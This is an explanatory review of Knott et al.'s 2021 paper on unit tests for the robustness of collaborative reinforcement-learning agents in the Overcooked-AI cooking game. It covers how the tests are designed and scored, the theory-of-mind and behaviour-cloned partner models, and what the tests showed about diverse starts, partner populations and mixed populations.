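# Unit tests for human-AI collaboration: "Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents" (Knott et al., 2021)

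## Why average reward can hide an agent's failures

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* is a paper about how to test AI agents that work alongside people. Its authors are Paul Knott of the University of Nottingham; Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah of UC Berkeley; and Sam Devlin, Kamil Ciosek and Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research. They posted the full paper on the preprint server arXiv in January 2021 and published a three-page extended abstract that May at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

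Knott and colleagues distrusted the usual measure of a game-playing agent, its average reward over many games. They thought an agent could have a good average and still fail badly with some of its users. So they borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers write short checks that a program gives the right output for one particular and often awkward input. Each of their tests sets a starting situation, a partner, and what the agent must do within a time limit to pass.

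### A kitchen for two

The game is Overcooked-AI, a simplified two-player version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to study how well AI agents coordinate with people. It is played on kitchen maps called layouts. At each timestep, a player moves in one of four directions, waits, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 timesteps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Players score only by serving soup, and each soup earns both players 20 points.

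Because the players share the reward, a good move for one depends on what the other does next. Carroll and colleagues describe a kitchen in which a person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The layout lets the agent serve faster and the person fetch onions faster, so the best plan is for the person to turn round and get an onion. But the person seems to be reaching for a dish. An agent that expects the person to play perfectly will also go for a dish, and the pot will still be missing its onion.

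Assuming that the other player is perfect does less harm in competitive games than in cooperative ones. The same authors illustrate this with two small game trees. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch worth 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it picks the branch worth 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets 1, the worst possible outcome, if the partner blunders.

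A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Let V(π, h) be the expected total reward when an agent with policy π plays with a partner whose policy is h. The best π is the one that maximises V(π, h), so it generally depends on h. The agent's designer does not control h and rarely knows it.

### Training with a stand-in for a person

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error to obtain more reward. Some agents in the 2019 study trained for 5 to 11 million timesteps each, according to Carroll and colleagues' appendix. At 400 timesteps a game, that is more than 12,000 games. No volunteer will play that many, so an agent can instead train with a copy of itself, which is called self-play, or with a human model, a program that stands in for the human partner.

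Behaviour cloning (BC) is a simple way to make a human model. The designer records people playing together and trains a network to predict which of six actions a person will take next from the state of the kitchen. The recordings mostly cover ordinary play, so errors compound in unfamiliar situations, where a wrong prediction leads to an even stranger situation. The BC models of 2019 sometimes got stuck walking into each other repeatedly. As a workaround, the researchers added a rule that made a model act at random after three timesteps in the same position.

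Once the human model exists, its policy stays fixed, so training becomes a single-player problem in which the partner's moves are part of the environment, like soup cooking. On most layouts, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start let it do the work and never learned to play well, so training began with self-play and shifted gradually to the human model.

Carroll and colleagues compared such agents with ones that had trained only with other AI agents, either in self-play or in a small group whose members trained with one another. They used five layouts, with 12 to 17 recorded human games for each. They built the human model used in training from half the recordings and a second BC model, the "proxy human", from the other half. The proxy human was the agents' partner in the tests. They trained each deep RL agent five times, from different random seeds, and ran 100 games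 of 400 timesteps for each pairing.

The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but drastically worse with the proxy human, where they struggled to match a plain behavior cloning (BC) model playing in their place. Agents that had trained with the human model did much better. A layout with two pots shows what had gone wrong. The self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, so when the partner filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup that nobody was making. This failure didn't show up in its self-play score because its partner there also used only the top pot.

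The pattern was weaker with real people. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants online and gave each of them one kind of agent for all five layouts. The agent trained with a human model did better than the others on three layouts and about as well on two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = .01 against self-play, p < .01 against group training). The researchers guess that the gap shrank because people adapt. For instance, participants learned to step out of the way of an agent that always took the same route to the serving counter.

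According to the appendix, many participants did not try to cook at all. They watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would break. The main analysis excluded these games, 41 in total. With them included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). Excluding them is defensible for measuring average teamwork, but they were arguably the most interesting games in the study for finding out how an agent copes with odd partners.

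### The argument against the average

Two years later Knott and colleagues made odd partners and odd situations their subject. Their case against average reward runs roughly as follows:

1. Deployment, the release of an agent to real users, changes what the agent meets, so games played beforehand are not a fair sample of the games to come.
2. Unusual situations form a long tail, and a test of any reasonable size will miss much of it.
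3. With enough users, some of those situations will occur anyway, and the failures may be serious.
4. So a high average reward does not show that an agent is robust.

Validation reward can hide failures just as training reward can. It is the average reward an agent earns with simulated partners held out from its training. Using held-out partners guards against an agent that has only learned the quirks of its training partner, but the reward is still averaged over whatever situations happen to arise. Knott and colleagues report it as a baseline to compare their tests against, and say they do not intend it as a measure of robustness.

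Average reward can hide rare failures, as an invented example shows. If an agent freezes in 1 game in 1,000 and the designer runs 200 test games, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 3,000 games. Over a million games after release, the same agent would freeze about 1,000 times. Even when the failure appears in testing, it may barely change the average. If normal games score 200 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and a frozen game scores nothing, one frozen game in 200 lowers the mean by 1 point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.4.

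Knott and colleagues argue that deep RL makes the problem worse. An agent that has found a high-reward routine has little incentive to explore the rest of the kitchen, so it may behave poorly there without losing reward in training. They report that trained agents can fail when someone has left irrelevant dishes on the counters, which a person would hardly notice.

The argument may rely less than its opening suggests on the claim that deployment changes the agent's situation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) separate that claim from the effect of scale. Even if test inputs and real inputs come from the same source, a test of hundreds or thousands of queries can miss failures that appear among billions. The same is true in the invented example, where only the number of games changes at release.

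*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), an OpenAI study with Carroll as corresponding author, also gives some evidence of how large the change can be. It replayed users' conversations with an earlier chatbot, using a new model, and predicted how often the new model would misbehave. The worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21. The study attributes most of its largest errors to imperfect simulation of the chatbot's working environment, such as its tools. Relying on the older model's conversations would by itself have produced errors of about 2.5-fold at most. That is a modest shift, but it was measured between successive versions of one product with plenty of real traffic, whereas Knott and colleagues had no earlier deployment to draw on.

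### Testing with people, or hunting for failures

Knott and colleagues first tried the natural response, which is to test with real people. In their preliminary experiments, people's play was so noisy and varied that they could learn little without huge samples. They give no figures for those trials, so readers can't check how large the noise was. Their claim is believable, though, because in the 2019 study one decision about uncooperative players changed whether a result was statistically significant.

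Later researchers still run human trials, which seem well suited to comparing averages. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, tested six kinds of agent with 40 people and found a significant 38% improvement over the previous best method on the harder of two layouts. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) used 73 participants. In both studies every participant played with every kind of agent, which removes some of the noise from differences between people. But trials of this size are likely to miss rare failures. In 73 games with one kind of agent, a fault that occurs in 1 game in 1,000 has about a 7% chance of appearing at all.

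Jonathan Uesato and colleagues argued in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) that testers should search adversarially for situations in which an agent fails, because ordinary evaluation is very inefficient at detecting rare catastrophes and can create a false sense of safety. Knott and colleagues cite this work but doubt that the method carries over to collaboration. An adversary that controls the agent's partner can stand at the serving counter and block every delivery of soup. The reward is then zero for any agent, so the tester learns nothing about the one being tested. Restricting the adversary avoids this problem, but the adversary may then behave unlike any real person.

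That objection was fair in 2021. It now holds only against crude versions of the search. Chaudhary and colleagues, who use an adversary for training, let it choose partners only from a generative model that had learned from cooperative play, and they freeze the model so that the adversary cannot teach it sabotage. The adversary also pursues a different goal. It maximises regret, which is the score a partner earns with a copy of itself minus the score it earns with the agent:

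Regret = V(h, h) − V(π, h)

When the adversary simply minimised the team's score, it settled on partners that did things like stand still in a corner. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing a partner that blocks the counter, because that partner scores nothing with a copy of itself and so has zero regret.

A search for high regret can miss an agent's failures with a partner who stands still. People sometimes stop moving because they are thinking or have left the keyboard, and a good agent should then cook and serve alone where the layout allows it. But a motionless partner scores zero with its own copy, so regret will not be high even if the agent handles the case badly. Knott and colleagues include this case in their tests. Their concern about restricted adversaries also remains, because the generative model learned from simulated partners, not from people.

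### What the argument leaves unproved

If all four steps hold, a high average reward is not enough to show that an agent is robust. But hand-written situations are a better test only if they resemble the ones in which the agent would fail in deployment, and nothing in the argument independently supports that assumption.

Knott and colleagues brainstormed test cases, then watched trained agents play and joined in themselves, deliberately behaving oddly, and turned what they noticed into further tests. They concede on their conference poster that a test suite cannot guarantee full coverage of edge cases, and add in the paper that even a perfect score would not imply robustness. But they had no record of failures from a released Overcooked agent to check their list against. Brainstorming may miss rare failures just as random sampling does, and the gaps are harder to see because nobody can calculate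 how likely a brainstorm is to miss a fault of a given frequency, as a designer can for a sample of 200 games.

Failing a unit test should count for more than passing one. An agent that fails where any sensible player would know what to do has a real fault, however rarely the situation arises, whereas a pass shows only that the agent can handle that situation and perhaps similar ones.

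## How the unit tests are built and scored

The right move in Overcooked often depends on the other player, so Knott and colleagues sort their tests by how much the agent needs to know about its partner.

### Three categories

Each test has a partner h, a success condition C and a time limit T. A test measures state robustness if C would stay roughly the same with a different partner in place of h. State robustness is whether the agent acts sensibly in an unusual situation, whoever its partner is. If C would have to change, the test measures agent robustness, which is whether the agent acts sensibly with an unusual partner.

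An agent can recognise some partners only from their past behaviour. A partner who has left the keyboard looks, at any one moment, the same as one who is about to move, and the agent can tell them apart only by noticing that several timesteps have passed without a move. Knott and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, agent robustness with memory. In the ordinary agent robustness tests, the current position is enough for the agent to choose a response, because the same response suits several types of partner.

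The suite has ten types of test. A dispenser, in the table below, is a spot where players collect fresh onions or dishes.

| Category | Starting situation | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| State robustness | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State robustness | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State robustness | The agent is holding the wrong object for the circumstances | Put it down on a counter |
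| State robustness | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Adapt and keep playing as normal |
| State robustness | The counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Play as normal |
| Agent robustness | The agent needs an object, but the partner is blocking the dispenser | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Agent robustness | Both players hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object down on a counter |
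| Agent robustness | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| Agent robustness with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Agent robustness with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

A person would quickly work out what to do in any of these situations, but trained agents fail in them. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that agents from the 2019 study often stand in corners, or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, when a human player leaves plates on several counters.

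The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. *Into the Minds of the Chefs* (Ruhdorfer, 2023), a master's thesis that adapted the suite to two other layouts, classes the blocked dispenser and the duplicate object as tests of state robustness. By the original criterion, the duplicate object tests agent robustness, because the right action depends on the partner. If both players hold an onion and the partner is nearer the pot, the agent should put its onion down, but if the partner has stopped playing, the agent should use its own.

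The choice affects how to read a category's score. Ruhdorfer's thesis files only the "move aside" tests under agent robustness. On one of the two layouts, it lists no usable starting positions for those tests but still reports agent robustness scores, which presumably come from the duplicate-object test alone.

### From a list of situations to a suite

Knott and colleagues built the suite in three steps. They first listed general situations for each category: undelivered soups, an agent holding something useless, a partner who has just started learning the game, and a partner who likes delivering soups.

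Knott et al. then turned each situation into one or two concrete cases where the right behaviour would be obvious to a person with enough time to plan. At this step they also added the success condition and the time limit.

In the third step, the researchers watched and played with trained agents, steering games into parts of the kitchen that the agents rarely saw in training. They made the new situations they found concrete in the same way.

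Knott et al. developed this procedure on layouts from the 2019 study and worried that it might work only on those, so they designed four new layouts and wrote a new test suite for them. Bottleneck has a corridor that only one player can pass through at a time. Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the fastest route runs through the middle, where there is usually space for one player. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach but the other objects are awkward to reach.

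Each test has several starting positions, with the players and the objects on the counters in different places. Ordinary software tests rarely need this, because a programmer can read the code to see which inputs are handled the same way, then check one or two of each kind. Testers can't group inputs like this for a neural network, where even moving an onion one square along a counter can change what a trained agent does, though it wouldn't change what a sensible player would do. With only one starting position, a tester could easily mistake the result of a lucky or unlucky arrangement for the agent's general ability.

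Ruhdorfer's version, for example, has 54 variants on one layout and 58 on the other. Most situations have two to eight variants on each layout.

The tests also need partners. Some stand still or move at random, which takes almost no programming. For many of the others, Ruhdorfer used Knott and colleagues' theory-of-mind (ToM) model, a hand-coded model of a human that plans tasks and has adjustable human-like flaws. Ruhdorfer kept their settings for two versions, one cooperative and one greedy. The greedy version ignores the agent when planning a route and never steps aside when they collide, so it can play the stubborn partner who insists on delivering a soup.

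### One test from start to score

In one of the paper's examples, a state robustness test, the pot on the left still needs an onion, the partner is already holding a dish, and the agent is in the best position to fetch the onion. The scene resembles the one from the 2019 study in which a person seemed to be reaching for a dish, but here the partner already has it, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

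To pass, the agent must pick up an onion and put it in the pot within a time limit, which Knott and colleagues do not give in timesteps. This is the right action whether the partner is an expert, a beginner or someone who has walked away from the keyboard. The partner is holding a dish, so they cannot pick up an onion, and the dish is of no use until there is soup to put in it.

The testers run the test 50 times and record each run as a success or a failure. The score is the share of successes:

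Score = (number of runs in which the agent meets C within T) / 50

For example, a hypothetical agent that succeeds in 31 of 50 runs scores 62%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points if the runs are independent.

Knott and colleagues don't make clear how they divide the 50 runs among the starting positions, so a score of 62% is ambiguous. With five positions and ten runs each, an agent could earn that score by succeeding about six times in ten from every position, or by succeeding every time from three positions, once from the fourth and never from the fifth. In the second case, the agent has a specific weakness that its designer could look for, rather than being unreliable everywhere.

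The paper's scores are averages over whole categories. If the five state tests count equally, an agent that always passes four of them and always fails the fifth scores 80%. Programmers normally treat a single failing test as a bug to fix, but they would struggle to find it from that score. Knott and colleagues break their results down by category and layout, not by type of test, so their criticism of average reward partly applies to their own scores. Anyone who runs the suite can easily fix this by recording each test's result separately.

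### When the right action is unclear

If the partner in this example were holding nothing, the agent's best choice would depend on what the partner prefers to do. The pot would still need an onion, and somebody would soon need a dish. The agent should get the dish if the partner prefers to fetch onions, and the onion if the partner prefers to serve. Nothing in the position shows which the partner prefers, so either choice could be wasteful.

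Knott and colleagues discarded situations that they could not make unambiguous. They found such situations relatively rare and thought the remaining tests were more than enough to evaluate the agents of the time. For more robust agents, they suggest restoring these situations and passing any agent that does one of several reasonable things. Here, an agent would pass if it fetched either the onion or the dish.

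A test of that kind would catch an agent that freezes or wanders off, but not one that fetches the onion every time, whatever its partner is doing. This gap is serious because such rigid habits made the self-play agents of 2019 fail in the kitchen with two pots. To catch them, the tester would have to let the game run until the partner shows a preference, then check whether the agent adapts to it.

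The discarded cases may well be a small part of the researchers' list. But they include situations where the players have to work out who does what, which is much of what makes collaboration hard.

### Checking the suite against known players

Knott and colleagues checked the suite by running their ToM model on it, set to be as capable as possible. They expected this model to be much more robust than a trained agent because people had written its planning rules. In an appendix, they also report scores for ToM models fitted to human play and for the best behaviour-cloned model on each layout.

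| Player | State robustness | Agent robustness | Agent robustness with memory | Average validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToM model, maximum ability | 86% | 95% | 75% | not reported |
| ToM model, fitted to human data | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Behaviour-cloned model | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The first row shows that a program can pass most of the tests, so low scores elsewhere don't simply mean that the tests are impossible to pass. This result is weaker evidence that the tests capture sensible play, because the same researchers wrote the planner and the success conditions, and probably had the same idea of good cooking for both. If the test partners were like those in Ruhdorfer's adaptation, the planner was also often playing with another version of itself.

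The other two rows support the case against average reward. The fitted ToM model and the behaviour-cloned model earn similar validation rewards, but the ToM model passes nearly four times as many state robustness tests.

#### Passing memory tests without a memory

The ToM model uses past play in only one way: a rule makes it act at random when it has been stuck for some time. Knott and colleagues did not expect this rule to help much, so they predicted that the model would do poorly on the memory tests. It scored 75%, higher than the deep RL agents, even though those agents have recurrent networks that carry information from one timestep to the next.

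Knott and colleagues take the results as a sign that the tests capture reasonable behaviour in a wide variety of situations. Another explanation is that an agent can pass many of the memory tests without remembering anything. The required response to a motionless or random partner is to take over its tasks. An agent that always does the most urgent job itself will often do this without noticing that anything is wrong.

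Ruhdorfer's list of variants makes this more plausible. In 8 of the 20 memory variants on each layout, the partner is holding nothing, or nothing useful at that moment, so even an agent that considers what its partner is carrying has no reason to wait.

A pair of tests could separate memory from a general tendency to do the work. Each would open with a few timesteps in which the agent watches its partner, and both openings would end in the same state. In one test the partner has stood still throughout, so the agent should take over, while in the other the partner has just walked up to do the job, so the agent should leave the job to the partner. An agent without memory must take over with the same probability p in both tests. On that first decision it passes one test with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, which averages 50% whatever p is, whereas an agent that remembers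 the opening can pass both.

#### Why the imitators did badly

Behaviour-cloned models are trained to imitate people, so their low scores raise doubts about whether the suite captures what people find obvious, as it is supposed to. Either the models imitate people badly in these situations, or the tests require something that people don't do.

There are good reasons to doubt the models. Knott and colleagues had between 28 and 31 usable recordings for each new layout, and trained each set of models on only about half of them. The tests also put the models in unfamiliar situations, where their errors compound. Their competence in ordinary play may also come partly from the rule that gets stuck players moving. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), the 2019 study built this rule into the game, not into the models. Knott and colleagues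 do not say whether it applied during the unit tests.

The tests could also be too strict about time. The ToM models fitted to human play pause on about 60% of timesteps on average, because people cannot think and press keys fast enough to move on every one. Suppose a test takes eight actions and allows 20 timesteps (both numbers are invented). A player who never pauses finishes in eight timesteps, but one who pauses 60% of the time finishes within the limit in only about 58% of runs, even if every move is correct.

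Slowness cannot explain much of the behaviour-cloned models' 21% pass rate on the state robustness tests, because the fitted ToM models pause as often as people do and still passed 81%. The low pass rate therefore looks like a fault in the behaviour-cloned models.

The agent robustness scores are harder to interpret, partly because an agent may pass many of these tests by chance. An agent that acts at random passed 53% of them on one of Ruhdorfer's layouts and none on the other. Random steps often take an agent out of its partner's way, which may explain the higher figure. Knott and colleagues report no random baseline for their layouts, so it is unclear whether the behaviour-cloned models' 45% reflects any skill.

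The researchers don't report scores for people either. The claim that the right action is obvious to a human is their own judgement, and a small experiment could check it. Volunteers would play from the same starting positions, with the same partners and time limits. Noise spoiled the researchers' earlier human trials, but it should be less of a problem in this experiment because everyone would face the same few situations and either pass or fail.

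### What a perfect score would leave open

Passing every run of every test would not rule out failures, even in the situations tested. After 50 successes in 50 independent runs, an agent's true failure rate on that test could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

The larger problem is situations the suite doesn't cover. A kitchen with ten free counters, each empty or holding an onion, a dish or a soup, has 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) possible arrangements before counting where the players stand. A handful of starting positions samples very few of them. Knott and colleagues use several positions per test because irrelevant details can change what a trained agent does. For the same reason, an agent that succeeds from those positions may still fail from others.

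A computer can search more of these arrangements than a person can write down. Knott and colleagues point out that automatically generated tests find many faults in ordinary software. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) applies a similar idea to Overcooked. Its method estimates how much each small change to the normal starting state, such as a dish on an empty counter within reach, would harm the agent's performance, then combines the most harmful changes. This could supply many more state robustness tests, at least where the agent should carry on as normal. In other cases, a person would still have to decide what the agent should do.

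Partners are much harder to list. The 2025 study avoids the problem by having one agent control both players. In Knott and colleagues' suite, the memory tests cover only a partner who stands still and one who acts at random. Their original list also included experts and beginners, but neither has its own test type.

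## What the tests showed about three ways of training agents

Knott and colleagues used the suite to test three changes to the 2019 training method, in which an agent learns by playing with one behaviour-cloned model of a person. They replaced the human model with a better one, used a population of models instead of one, and added diverse starts, in which training games begin from states in recorded human games. They measured each agent's validation reward as well as its test scores, to see whether the two measures would lead to the same conclusions.

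### The experiment

The main experiments used the four new layouts (Bottleneck, Room, Center Objects and Center Pots). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played the recorded human games. The researchers removed games in which the players seemed disengaged and split the rest into two groups with similar average reward. They used one group to build training partners and the other to build validation partners.

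The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep RL algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. They had recurrent networks, so they could in principle work out during a game what sort of partner they had. The researchers trained every kind of agent from five random seeds and stopped each run when the reward had not improved for 5 million timesteps. Each run took 16 to 48 hours. They then measured validation reward with 20 held-out partners: 10 behaviour-cloned models and 10 theory-of-mind (ToM) models.

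### How the theory-of-mind model plays

The theory of mind (ToM) model was the attempt at a better human model. "Theory of mind" is the psychological term for reasoning about what others believe and intend. The model is a hand-written planner, so unlike a behaviour-cloned model, it can work out what needs doing in any state of the kitchen.

At each timestep, the model lists the jobs to be done, such as delivering a soup or putting an onion in the pot, in order of priority. It chooses a job, then a movement towards it.

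The choice of job depends largely on how greedy the model is. A fully greedy model takes the job at the top of the list, while a model with no greed divides the first N jobs between the two players to minimize their total steps. In an invented example, N is 2, the top job is to deliver a soup, and the next is to fetch an onion. The model needs 4 steps for the soup and 3 for the onion, while its partner needs 5 and 12. A fully greedy model delivers the soup and leaves the onion to its partner, for a total of 16 steps. A model with no greed fetches the onion and leaves the soup to its partner, for a total of 8.

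Some versions also infer what the partner is doing. They check whether the partner is carrying something useful or, failing that, has a useful object in view. If so, they assume the partner will do the matching job and remove it from the list of jobs to be done. This is a limited theory of mind because it doesn't account for the partner's skill or habits. The model would expect even an inactive partner holding an onion to put it in the pot.

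The movement settings control how often the model pauses, whether it steps aside after a collision and whether it plans its route around the partner. A rationality coefficient β controls how often it strays from the shortest path. In the usual Boltzmann form, the probability of a move a falls exponentially with its cost c(a):

P(a) ∝ exp(−β · c(a))

With β = 0, the model moves at random. If it had only two moves to choose from, one a step longer than the other, it would pick the shorter one about 73% of the time with β = 1 and almost always with β = 20.

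An agent trained with a single ToM partner used the version that best fitted the human recordings. For populations, the researchers first took many sets of parameters from the same fitting procedure, but the resulting models were nearly alike. This would be expected if the procedure fitted all the players together, because the spread in parameters would then reflect uncertainty about a typical player rather than differences between players. The researchers therefore chose varied settings by hand and played against the models to check that they still seemed human.

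### Populations, diverse starts and five predictions

When an agent trains with a population of human models, the training program picks one at random for each game. Most of the populations had 20 members. The behaviour-cloned members all learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random seed, because no single person had played enough games to be cloned individually.

Diverse starts are meant to address a different problem. An agent that has learned a good routine encounters few situations outside it during training. Knott and colleagues were not sure whether diverse starts would help. People may get into different situations with an AI than with each other, in which case the agent would be practising in the wrong states.

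The researchers made five predictions:

| Prediction | Verdict in the full paper |
|---|---|
| H1: test scores and validation reward will often disagree | Supported, though populations moved both the same way |
| H2: diverse starts will raise state robustness | Supported |
| H3: a ToM partner will give better state robustness than a behaviour-cloned one | Supported, but only without diverse starts |
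| H4: populations will raise robustness, especially to unusual partners | Weakly opposed: they helped with behaviour-cloned models but not with ToM models |
| H5: a mixed population will beat either kind alone | Contradicted: on the tests it was about level with the behaviour-cloned population |

### Diverse starts

Diverse starts raised test scores in all but one combination of test category and training partner, but validation reward stayed level for some agents and fell for others. A designer who looked only at reward would therefore have seen some reason to avoid diverse starts.

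The full paper and Knott and colleagues' extended abstract disagree about which agents lost reward. The paper separates them by the kind of partner and the abstract by the number of partners. Taken literally, the two accounts match in only two of the four cases:

| Partners in training | Reward with diverse starts, full paper | Reward with diverse starts, extended abstract |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour-cloned model | Level | Level |
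| 20 behaviour-cloned models | Level | Lower |
| One ToM model | Lower | Level |
| 20 ToM models | Lower | Lower |

The paper and the abstract also differ on which tests showed notable improvement. The paper lists the state and agent robustness tests, while the abstract lists the state and memory tests. These differences don't undermine the main finding, because in both accounts the tests and the reward lead to different conclusions.

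It is less clear why robustness should lower reward. Knott and colleagues compare it to image classification, where networks that resist adversarial examples (images altered to fool them) tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. A more mundane explanation is that training is limited. If validation games begin from the layout's normal starting position, an agent trained from diverse starts has spent less of its training on how those games open.

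Some of the improvement in test scores might also come from agents getting used to starting mid-game. A unit test drops the agent into the middle of a game, and diverse starts do the same in training. Without diverse starts, a recurrent agent reaches a half-finished soup only after many timesteps of play, with a memory of how it got there. If the tests start with that memory blank, they put the agent in a condition it has never met, even if the arrangement of onions is familiar. The paper does not describe how the tests set the memory. A tester could check for this effect by letting the agent watch a few timesteps of play before each test begins.

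This probably doesn't explain everything, since trained agents also go wrong in full games. *OvercookedV2* later found that diverse starting states also help separately trained agents play together. But on Center Pots, diverse starting states made agents with ToM partners worse at the agent robustness tests.

### A better human model

Without diverse starts, agents trained with a single ToM partner could do better on the state robustness tests than agents trained with a single behaviour-cloned partner. They did about the same or worse on the other tests, and their validation reward was almost identical. Knott and colleagues infer that training with the ToM partner lets an agent cope in more states but lowers its average ability, which would not have been apparent from the reward alone.

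With diverse starts, the advantage of training with the ToM partner disappeared. The researchers speculate that the partner adds no further benefit because it teaches an agent to handle some of the same states that diverse starts cover. But the results varied by layout. Agents trained with the ToM partner were still a little more robust on Center Objects and Room, but less robust on Bottleneck. The average shows no difference partly because these effects cancel out.

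Across all the settings, agents trained with ToM partners tended to do worse than agents trained with behaviour-cloned ones. This is odd, because the fitted ToM model had passed far more of the tests than the behaviour-cloned model. Evidently an agent learns whatever earns reward alongside its partner, rather than the partner's own skills, and a capable partner may leave it less to learn. Agents in the 2019 study had let a competent human model do the work, which is why training there began with self-play. Knott and colleagues kept that procedure, so this effect can be at most part of the explanation.

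### Populations

Agents trained with a varied population of behaviour-cloned models got higher test scores and validation reward than agents trained with a single model. This is a fairly strong result, because the single model was the best performer of the 20 that the researchers had trained.

Training with a population of ToM models usually made no difference or made the agents worse, again on both measures. The worst case was Center Pots, where agents trained with the population and diverse starts did much worse than the alternatives on the memory tests and in validation reward. Knott and colleagues are not sure what to make of the reversal. They suggest that the ToM models differ so much that the agent cannot learn to play with all of them, and that a larger network or longer training might help.

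To explore this, they trained a separate agent with each of the 20 ToM models on Counter Circuit, a layout from the 2019 study. The agents varied widely in both robustness and reward, which the researchers take as support for their explanation. But the variation would also fit a simpler explanation, that some of the 20 models are bad training partners and make the population as a whole worse to train with. Comparing one ToM model with 20 does not distinguish between these explanations, because the single model was the one that best fitted human play and the others were deliberately made to differ from it.

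Other results are just as hard to reconcile with the idea that there was too much diversity. Larger ToM populations did slightly better on every measure, up to the largest size tested, 500. A population with random settings beat the one whose settings the researchers had chosen for diversity, except on Bottleneck, where the hand-picked population did much better on the memory tests and in reward. The researchers did not measure how varied either population's play was, so it isn't clear which was more diverse.

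Diversity among training partners need not be harmful. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes agents trained with a population of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. In a similar cooking game, these agents scored significantly higher with new partners, including people, than agents trained with a behaviour-cloned partner.

### The mixed population

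The last comparison used a mixed population of 10 behaviour-cloned and 10 ToM models. Agents trained with this population did about as well on the tests as agents trained with 20 behaviour-cloned models. They were slightly better at agent robustness and slightly worse at the memory tests, and the researchers see no clear reason for either difference. The agents trained with the mixed population did get a significantly higher validation reward.

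Knott and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that the validation partners were the same mixture:

Validation reward = ½ (average with 10 behaviour-cloned models) + ½ (average with 10 ToM models)

An agent trained only with behaviour-cloned partners first plays with ToM partners in validation, where they make up half of its games. In an invented example, it earns 100 points with behaviour-cloned partners and 60 with ToM partners, for an average of 80. An agent trained with the mixed population might earn 95 and 85, for an average of 90. It would win by 10 points despite doing slightly worse with the behaviour-cloned partners, which imitate people most directly. The paper does not report scores for the two types of partner separately, but it would be easy to do so.

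The whole gain also came from Bottleneck. Since the average across the four layouts rose by 5 points, the score on Bottleneck must have risen by 20, or one extra soup per game. A gain there is plausible because ToM models differ in how readily they step aside, and one that rarely does can hold up everything in a one-person corridor until the agent learns to back out.

The short versions of the paper make the mixed population sound better than this. The extended abstract lists as a key finding that the mixed population "achieved the greatest robustness", but the sentence before it reports that reward improved while robustness on the tests stayed the same. Both could be true if the mixed population was the most robust by a very small margin. Knott and colleagues' poster includes only the more cautious claim that the mixture raises reward and tends to leave robustness unchanged.

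### The 65% ceiling

None of the deep RL agents passed more than 65% of the test runs, so even the best agent failed more than a third of the time in situations where the researchers thought any person would know what to do. An agent with that score may still deliver many soups in an ordinary game. VentureBeat's *Researchers propose using the game Overcooked to benchmark collaborative AI systems* wrongly reported the 65% as a score "in the video game", because Overcooked-AI has no percentage score.

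Speaking from memory on the podcast TalkRL, co-author Rohin Shah put the better agents' scores at "maybe 70%". Shah described the tests as a quick first check that was already hard to pass, and thought testers should look for something more scalable once agents score 95% or more.

Without a random baseline, it is hard to tell how much of a score like 65% is luck. The hand-written planner, at its most capable, scored above 65% in every category, so higher scores were possible.

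Each agent was also tested in the same kitchen where it had trained, an advantage that the ceiling does not reflect. Knott and colleagues suggest that real robustness probably requires training on many layouts. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2025) found that agents struggle when the kitchen and the partner are both new.

### Do the tests add information?

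Knott and colleagues' main claim, H1, is that the tests provide information that validation reward does not. The best evidence for it comes from diverse starts, where the researchers changed only the starting states, and test scores and validation reward diverged for several kinds of training partner. The mixed population is weaker evidence, because the disagreement may come from how they happened to compose the validation set. With 20 validation partners of some third kind, the reward might have stayed level too. Still, the reward probably made the agent look better than it was, and it counts in the tests' favor that their scores did not rise with it.

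The researchers call robustness and reward "relatively uncorrelated" on their poster but give no correlation coefficient. They could have calculated one from the 20 Counter Circuit agents, each of which has a reward and a set of test scores. It would have shown how much a designer who already knows an agent's reward learns from its test scores. They do report standard errors across the five seeds, which help show whether a single difference is noise.

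A low correlation between test scores and reward does not by itself show that the tests are useful, since coin tosses are also uncorrelated with reward. The tests are more informative than coin tosses because a failed run shows a recognisable mistake, such as leaving a finished soup on the counter. But the experiment lacks a third measure, such as how the same agents perform with real people who behave oddly, to show whether a designer should trust the test scores or the reward when they disagree.

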